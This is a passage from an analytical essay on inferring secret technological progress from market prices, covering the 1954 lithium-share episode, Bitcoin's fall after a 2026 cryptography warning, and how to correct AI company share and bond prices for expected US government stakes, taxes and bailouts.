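The government said only that it had exploded an "atomic device". Lithium Corporation's shares barely moved for several days, then rose, and by 23 March they were 48 percent above their price before the test. The New York Times had reported on 14 March that the device was a hydrogen bomb.

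Chow and colleagues oversimplify the story. The 461 percent gain covers all of 1954, including the two months before the test, and the other producers' shares also rose, all by more than the Dow.

### How much the lithium case proves

Investors could already read about lithium's possible use in hydrogen bombs. In 1952 Popular Science speculated that the bombs might contain lithium. On 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called the metal the key to a new hydrogen bomb and named three companies that produced it, including Lithium Corporation. Newhard points out that outsiders still couldn't know that Castle Bravo in particular would use lithium. But investors only had to believe that the government would buy a lot of the metal.

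Alchian may have written his memo before the article appeared, but his memories don't match the recorded prices. He recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and writing the memo in January. The shares fell to $3.50 in mid-September, ended the year at $5.125 and did not reach $13 until late March. If he wrote in early January, he had seen them rise only 46 percent from their September low. By the time they reached $13, the newspaper had already published the answer.

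Investors also had an ordinary reason to bid up the shares in late 1953, because on 30 November Lithium Corporation reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier.

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, compared the shares' performance in the last five months of 1953 with their average performance from January to July. The rise became statistically significant in mid-November, before the earnings report, though people who knew the results may have bought early. The finding also depends on the comparison period. If the period ends in June instead of July, the rise is no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. If it also includes April to December 1954, the rise is generally not significant until the end of March 1954. But those later months may be a poor measure of normal performance, since investors could still have been reacting to the bomb.

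The company was tiny, with roughly 548,000 shares that were together worth about $2.8 million at the end of 1953. They traded through dealers instead of on an exchange. A few determined buyers could have moved the price, whether they knew a secret, had read a magazine or liked the company.

Hindsight also makes the case look stronger. A random pick from the four metals would have been right a quarter of the time. Uranium shares also boomed in the 1950s, when the government was the main buyer of uranium, and Time's *The Future of Uranium* described one rush into the cheapest shares as "founded on paper claims and hope". An observer looking for soaring mining shares would have found many that revealed nothing. Newhard left out Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, whose shares could have shown whether investors wanted lithium in general or just one company.

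Investors were right about government demand, though, even if the share price was a poorer guide to profits. Lithium Corporation's sales rose from $2.3 million in 1953 to $12.2 million in 1956, and by about 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, was taking more than half of all lithium production. Newhard thinks this made the 1954 gains reasonable. But at the end of 1954 investors were paying 71 times that year's earnings per share, and 33 times the best earnings per share of the next five years.

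### Look at suppliers of scarce inputs

The Chinese government paid companies to make solar panels, and competition passed the benefit to buyers. The US government bought lithium when it was already in short supply, so its purchases raised the producers' sales. When a state backs a technology, the shares of companies that sell scarce inputs should therefore be more informative than those of the producers it subsidises. If a subsidy doubles the number of factories, they may all lose money but still need the inputs.

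This rule holds only partly in the solar industry. Of 99 listed Chinese solar companies, 56 made a profit in the first nine months of 2026, and together they earned 36.1 billion yuan, almost as much as the other 43 lost. The most profitable was Sungrow, which makes inverters, the devices that convert a panel's current for use on the grid. But producers of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, lost heavily because they had also built too much capacity. At the end of October they held about 587,000 tonnes of it, more than six months' supply. Profits also fell at most suppliers of equipment and materials in the third quarter. Sales of factory equipment depend on how many factories customers are adding, so equipment makers' shares can fall while people install more panels.

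The rule also fails when the government supports the supplier itself. In 2025, shares in the mining company Lithium Americas rose 96 percent in a day after reports that the US government wanted a stake of up to 10 percent (Boolchandani, 2026, *This Lithium Stock Just Shot 90% After Trump Made One Phone Call*). The company had never produced any lithium, and the news was little evidence of future demand for it.

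A supplier that depends on one government buyer is also vulnerable to changes in that buyer's needs. The AEC encouraged uranium mining for ten years, then announced that expanding production was no longer in the government's interest. Time reported that companies that made large new discoveries would probably find no market for them. Their prospects changed because the government had enough uranium, not because nuclear technology had failed.

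AI's scarce inputs include advanced chips and power equipment for data centres. If shares in the companies that make them rose much faster than other shares, investors would probably be expecting more data centres, regardless of which AI companies profited. That would be evidence about spending, which is only one part of a timeline. Similarly, observers could infer from lithium shares which metal the government wanted, but not whether the bomb would work. Even its designers underestimated the explosion, which they expected to be about 6 megatons and which turned out to be 15.

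### Bitcoin and the weaknesses in cryptography

Another secret also affected a market price. On 2 December 2026, three US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning* (Stone, 2026) explains that the announcement named no algorithm and no currency. Bitcoin relies on cryptographic signatures to ensure that only a coin's owner can spend it.

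The next day Bitcoin's price fell 13 percent and touched $50,926 (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*, 2026). By 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026). Two days later it had recovered to around $46,500 (Tangermann, *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, 2026).

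The timing suggests that investors reacted quickly to the warning. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, called Bitcoin's price "a prediction market" on whether its developers would upgrade its security before quantum computers arrived (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). If investors had ignored the danger until then and thought that broken signatures would make Bitcoin worthless, a 13 percent fall would mean they now saw a 13 percent chance of a break. But trading platforms also closed more than $2.2 billion of cryptocurrency bets within 24 hours, which probably pushed prices down further than investors' opinions alone would have.

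It is much less clear that traders knew the secret beforehand. Bitcoin had already fallen nearly 30 percent between 4 November and 2 December, and people who knew about the weaknesses may have been selling. But AI shares also fell sharply in November, and Anthropic had published research on future threats to encryption a few days before the official warning. A leak would be a more convincing explanation if other risky investments had held steady.

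People also couldn't tell from the price which algorithm was weak. Alchian could compare four metals and see that one stood out, but ether, XRP and Solana all fell sharply along with Bitcoin. Investors may have sold because they couldn't tell which currencies were safe.

The fall in Bitcoin's price is hard to use as a signal about AI timelines. AI had found flaws that human mathematicians had missed, which is a reason to expect faster progress, but an observer would have had to know in advance that such progress would lower Bitcoin's price. The price also fell in response to the announcement rather than the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found the weaknesses "in recent months", so anyone who used the fall to date the advance would have dated it too late.

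## Government support for American AI companies and how to correct for it

American AI companies receive much less direct state support than Chinese ones. By December 2026 the US government owned part of the chip maker Intel, and Congress had made it easier to build data centres and the power plants they need. Officials had discussed taking shares in the leading AI developers, but the White House had denied that it would rescue any of them. To correct an AI company's price for state support, an observer has to estimate how much support investors expect, including support that officials deny they will give.

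| Government action | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stake of about 10 percent in Intel | Completed in August 2025 |
| Stakes in nine quantum-computing companies | Agreed in May 2026 |
| Looser rules for some data-centre bonds | In effect since August 2026 |
| Faster permits for energy and infrastructure projects | Law since 3 December 2026 |
| Stake of 5 percent in OpenAI, and perhaps in its rivals | Early talks, according to press reports in July 2026 |
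| One-time tax of 50 percent of large AI companies' shares | Proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders |
| Nationalisation of AI developers that fail | Proposal by outside commentators |
| Rescue of AI companies or their lenders | The White House denies it, but some critics expect it |

### Stakes in technology companies

In August 2025 the government bought its stake in Intel at a discount, paying with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner*, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip making, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme that pays for military chips. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could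 take stakes in major AI companies*.

Courts may strike down these deals. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that a ruling against the Intel stake would have "broad ramifications" for many of the others (Fortune, 2026).

President Trump confirmed on 5 June 2026 that he was considering government stakes in AI developers. He described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" but did not say how large the stakes would be. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea.

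OpenAI was much keener. The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, adds that the talks were at an early stage, that other AI developers might have to give similar stakes and that Congress might have to approve the plan.

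Anthropic's position is less clear. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, but Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. In June the company had mentioned sovereign wealth funds in a policy paper. The government had also blacklisted Anthropic twice by mid-June, according to Fortune (2026), and it restricted exports of the company's best models for a few weeks that summer. Investors in Anthropic therefore had to consider that the government might harm the company as well as help it.

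Senator Sanders's tax would take far more than OpenAI has offered. The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* reports that the tax would also give the government seats on the companies' boards. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI's offer is a hedge against a measure like this. That is plausible, because giving away 5 percent of the company would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a 50 percent tax by ten percentage points.

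### How share prices reacted to earlier stakes

Schaeffer's Research (2026) lists how some share prices moved on the day the government took a stake. Intel's rose 5.5 percent on 22 August 2025. MP Materials, which mines rare earth metals, rose 50 percent on 10 July 2025, when the Defense Department became its largest shareholder. These figures are not adjusted for how the rest of the market moved.

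The rise in Intel's share price understates how much investors valued the rest of the news, such as a better chance of future help, because the deal also reduced existing shareholders' stake in the company. If investors had already counted on the $8.9 billion, shareholders gave up about a tenth of Intel for nothing, and the price should have fallen by about a tenth. Since it rose, investors must have thought the rest of the news was worth roughly a sixth of Intel's value. If they had not expected Intel to receive any of the $8.9 billion, it was new money for a company worth a little over $100 billion. The price should then have fallen by only one or two percent, so the rest of the news was worth about 7 percent of Intel's value.

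Neither figure is reliable. Newspapers had reported the talks eight days earlier, so part of the reaction came before the announcement. American shares also rose generally on the day of the announcement, after the Federal Reserve chair hinted at lower interest rates.

MP Materials provides little evidence about the effect of government ownership alone, because its deal also included a guaranteed minimum price for its metals and a commitment to buy its magnets. Those terms would have raised the share price even if the government had taken no shares.

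OpenAI's or Anthropic's value also might not rise the way Intel's did. Intel was struggling and needed the money. The leading AI developers could still raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors in late 2026, so they had less to gain from a government shareholder than Intel did, and more to lose.

### The permitting law

Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law speeds up federal approval of power plants, transmission lines, pipelines and other large projects. It tightens deadlines for environmental reviews, which often take five years or more, exempts projects with little federal involvement, and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). It also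 makes permits harder for a later administration to withdraw (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). Blum calls it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

Some critics call the law a bailout. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. They classify the law as a covert bailout and acknowledge that it pledges no public money. The law also adds to the companies' costs in one respect, since it is meant to make data-centre developers pay for their own power.

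For someone forecasting AI, it matters more whether the law changes what companies build. If AI share prices rise because the law lets data centres open two years sooner, the rise correctly reflects faster progress, and subtracting the law's effect would make the forecast worse. Forecasters need to correct only for support that raises profits without speeding up the technology. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also describe an example of such support, the White House's request in November that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Such limits would protect AI developers from paying damages but would do little to improve their models.

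The law could even lower AI share prices. It helps every company that wants to build, so computing power may become more plentiful and cheaper, and profits may shrink as they did for solar panel makers.

The market's reaction would be hard to measure. By the time Trump signed the bill, he had promised to do so, and the House had passed it by 249 votes to 176. The Senate vote on 19 November was probably bigger news, because the bill's chances would have been worse once Democrats took control in January. But on the same day Bloomberg reported that Trump had warned against regulations that would stifle the AI industry, so a rise in AI shares could have reflected either the vote or the warning.

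### Whether the government would rescue AI companies

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow more against the same equipment. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

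That reason is convincing if one company fails for reasons of its own, but not if several fail together, which is when governments have usually stepped in. Officials also denied for years that they guaranteed Fannie Mae's debt, so investors have learned not to take such statements literally. Bessent has not prepared the public for a rescue either. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he played down the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk.

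Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, and her co-editor Kristina Karlsson still predict that a financial bailout will follow the permitting law, which they call a "regulatory AI bailout" (Raskin (2026), in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*). They compare the law to two from the early 1980s that loosened the rules for failing savings and loan associations. The associations took greater risks, and the eventual rescue cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

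Raskin also argues that the administration would not need Congress. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Fed to lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". But since 2010 the law has required such lending to be open to a broad group of borrowers, so the Fed could not design a programme for OpenAI alone. It could more easily support everyone who had lent to data centres.

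Any rescue would meet opposition from both left and right. The Revolving Door Project (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, urged Democrats to reject in advance any use of public funds to save the industry. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) had already argued that refusing would also win elections, and *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) asks policymakers to prepare now to resist the companies' demands. On the right, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) warns of a rescue in 2027. This opposition probably makes a rescue less likely, but it also shows that people who follow Washington closely think one could happen.

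Bond prices suggest that investors were not counting on government help for the weaker companies. CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply in October 2026, and Raskin reports that investors were racing to buy credit-default swaps, which insure lenders against default. Fannie Mae's lenders were far calmer in the months before its rescue. But CoreWeave only rents out computing power, and investors might still expect the government to save OpenAI, or the whole industry in a general crash.

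A rescue could also save the companies' research but leave their shares worthless. Schneier and Sanders propose such a rescue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. (Nathan Sanders has no connection to the proposal for a 50 percent tax.) They want the government to turn the two companies into public laboratories if they fail. They consider the companies "too valuable to let die" but oppose any golden parachute for investors.

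### Correcting a share price

The following illustration uses OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion from March 2026 and invents the other numbers. Suppose the company will be worth $2,000 billion if it succeeds and $100 billion if it fails, both in today's money. If investors want no extra return for risk, the price is an average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, and the chance of success is

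p = (P − F) / (S − F)

where P is the price, S is the value in success and F is the value in failure. Here that gives 752/1,900, or about 40 percent.

Suppose investors see a 50 percent chance that the government would rescue the company if it failed, and that a rescue would leave the shares worth $350 billion. The average value in failure is then $225 billion. Because investors would lose less in a failure, a smaller chance of success justifies the same price. The government might also take part of the gains if the company succeeded, through a tax or a cheaply acquired stake. Investors who expect to keep less of the gains must be more confident of success to pay $852 billion.

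| What investors expect | Value in success | Value in failure | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government action | $2,000 billion | $100 billion | 40% |
| A possible rescue | $2,000 billion | $225 billion | 35% |
| The state takes a fifth of the value in success | $1,600 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| Both | $1,600 billion | $225 billion | 46% |
| Nationalisation after failure, with nothing for shareholders | $2,000 billion | $0 | 43% |

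An observer who knows only that investors expect the government to get involved therefore can't tell whether 40 percent is too high or too low. In this example, the effects of the rescue and the taking of gains cancel out if the government takes just under a tenth of the value in success. If it takes less, the observer should lower the estimate, and if it takes more, raise it.

The direction also depends on the price investors pay for the company. The next table changes only that price and keeps the other values the same. The last row uses the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in late 2026.

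| Price of the company | No government action | Rescue only | Rescue, and the state takes a fifth of the value in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 16% | 10% | 13% |
| $852 billion | 40% | 35% | 46% |
| $1,250 billion | 61% | 58% | 75% |

When the company looks likely to fail, the rescue matters most, so the full correction lowers the estimate. The correction raises the estimate when the company looks likely to succeed, because the state's share of the gains then matters most. Without the correction, the same policies could make investors look more optimistic than they are about a struggling company and more pessimistic than they are about a successful one.

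The actual proposals differ greatly in size. If investors were sure that OpenAI would give away 5 percent of its shares, whatever happened to the company, the implied chance of success would rise only from 40 to 42 percent. If they were sure of the 50 percent tax, it would rise to 84 percent. A government can also take value without taking many shares. Deutscher notes that the government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto factory closures. A similar right over an AI developer might let officials delay a model or refuse a customer, and that would be hard to price.

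The assumed value of success is a larger source of error than state support. If success were worth $3,000 billion instead of $2,000 billion, the implied chance of success without any government action would be 26 percent, and if it were worth $1,500 billion, 54 percent. That range is wider than the gap between the estimates for a rescue and for the state taking a fifth, and as with any reverse valuation, nobody knows the right figure. Success here also does not necessarily mean transformative AI, since a company could be worth $2,000 billion without it.

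### Why a bond needs a larger correction

Suppose an AI company's bond yields 3 percentage points more than a comparable Treasury, and lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default. If the spread only compensates them for expected losses, rearranging the formula from the bank studies gives

yearly default risk = spread / (loss in default × chance of no rescue)

If investors expect no rescue and a 60 percent loss in a default, a spread of 3 percentage points implies a default risk of 3/60, or 5 percent a year. If they expect the government to pay lenders in full in half of defaults, their average loss falls to 30 percent, so the same spread implies a risk of 10 percent a year. The implied chance of at least one default over ten years rises from 40 to 65 percent.

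The same 50 percent chance of rescue raises the chance of failure implied by the share price only from 60 to 65 percent, but it doubles the default risk implied by the bond. This is because shareholders pay mostly for success, while lenders receive the same payment however well the company does, and the whole spread compensates them for failure. In the first calculation, the chance of ending up with a failed company accounts for only about $60 billion of the $852 billion price. Rescues also tend to protect lenders before shareholders, so the true difference is probably larger than in this example, which assumes that both gain.

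The direction of the correction is also clearer for bonds. Lenders do not share in a company's gains, so the government cannot take any of those gains from them, and an expected rescue almost always means that the business is riskier than the spread suggests. One exception is that lenders who thought a government might nationalise the company and make them accept losses would demand a higher spread than the business alone justified.

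The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. If the true chance of rescue is between 40 and 60 percent, the yearly default risk is between 8.3 and 12.5 percent. Part of the spread may also compensate lenders for holding a bond that is hard to sell. If that part is one percentage point, the yearly default risk is 3.3 percent assuming no chance of rescue and 6.7 percent assuming a 50 percent chance. The government can also change how much of this compensation lenders require. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data-centre bonds from rules on packaging and selling debt. If this made the bonds easier to sell, their spreads could have narrowed without the borrowers becoming any safer.

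Even a perfectly corrected bond spread measures only the risk of default. Data-centre companies might default because AI is progressing slowly, but also because they have built too much or because a cheaper rival has taken their customers. Bonds are therefore most useful for estimating how much government support investors expect, which an observer can use to correct the share price.

### Estimating what investors expect

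One way to measure expected support is to compare an AI company with a similar company that the government would probably let fail. Suppose the AI company pays a spread of 3 points, while a company outside AI with the same debts, volatility and likely loss in default pays 6. If nothing else separates them, investors think there is a 50 percent chance that the government will save the AI company's lenders. If the second company pays 5 points instead, the implied chance is 40 percent.

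A fair match is hard to find. Comparing two AI companies won't work if investors expect the government to save both, because the difference between their spreads would then be zero. A power or telecommunications company may have similar debts, but its equipment probably keeps its value longer than AI chips do. Companies that the government has already helped are unusual too. It chose Intel, for example, partly because Intel was weak. The estimate would also need frequent updating, as it did for China's state-owned borrowers.

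Political news allows a second estimate because it can change the chance of a rescue without changing the business. Suppose a spread of 3 points widens to 3.3 after an official rules out a bailout. If default risk and the expected loss stay the same, the chance of no rescue must have grown by a tenth, for example from 50 to 55 percent. Friar's remark and Sacks's reply can serve as a test because they came within two days of each other and had opposite implications for a rescue. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, but an observer could compare the spreads of its most indebted suppliers with those of similar companies outside AI on those two days.

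A court ruling on the Intel stake would be an even better test, because investors would learn something about the government's powers and almost nothing about chips. If shares in the companies that had given up stakes fell more than those of their competitors, the difference would show how much investors valued having the government as an owner. That difference would include both the promise of future help and the grants themselves, which the companies might have to return.

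The option method that economists used on the banks fits Sacks's argument well, because it can detect when a government would let one company fail but not a whole industry. Options on large chip makers have traded for years, but Anthropic's shares have been on the market only since November 2026, and OpenAI's are still private. For now, the method could measure expected support for the AI developers' suppliers, but not for the developers.

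Forecasts of government action can supply some of the missing numbers. In June 2026, for example, FutureSearch (2026) put the chance that the federal government would take a stake in Anthropic by January 2027 at 20 percent. That forecast covers a stake of any size. A 20 percent chance of the government taking 5 percent of the company without paying would lower the share price by about 1 percent, while the same chance of it taking half would lower the price by 10 percent.

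The government's share of the gains is the hardest input to estimate. Bond spreads contain almost no information about it, and options that insure against a crash don't depend on what happens if a company does well. The remaining evidence is how shares react to news about taxes and government stakes, but the reaction is usually too small to measure. If a headline raised the chance of a 50 percent tax by two percentage points, AI shares should fall by about 1 percent, and they often move more than that on days without news from Washington.
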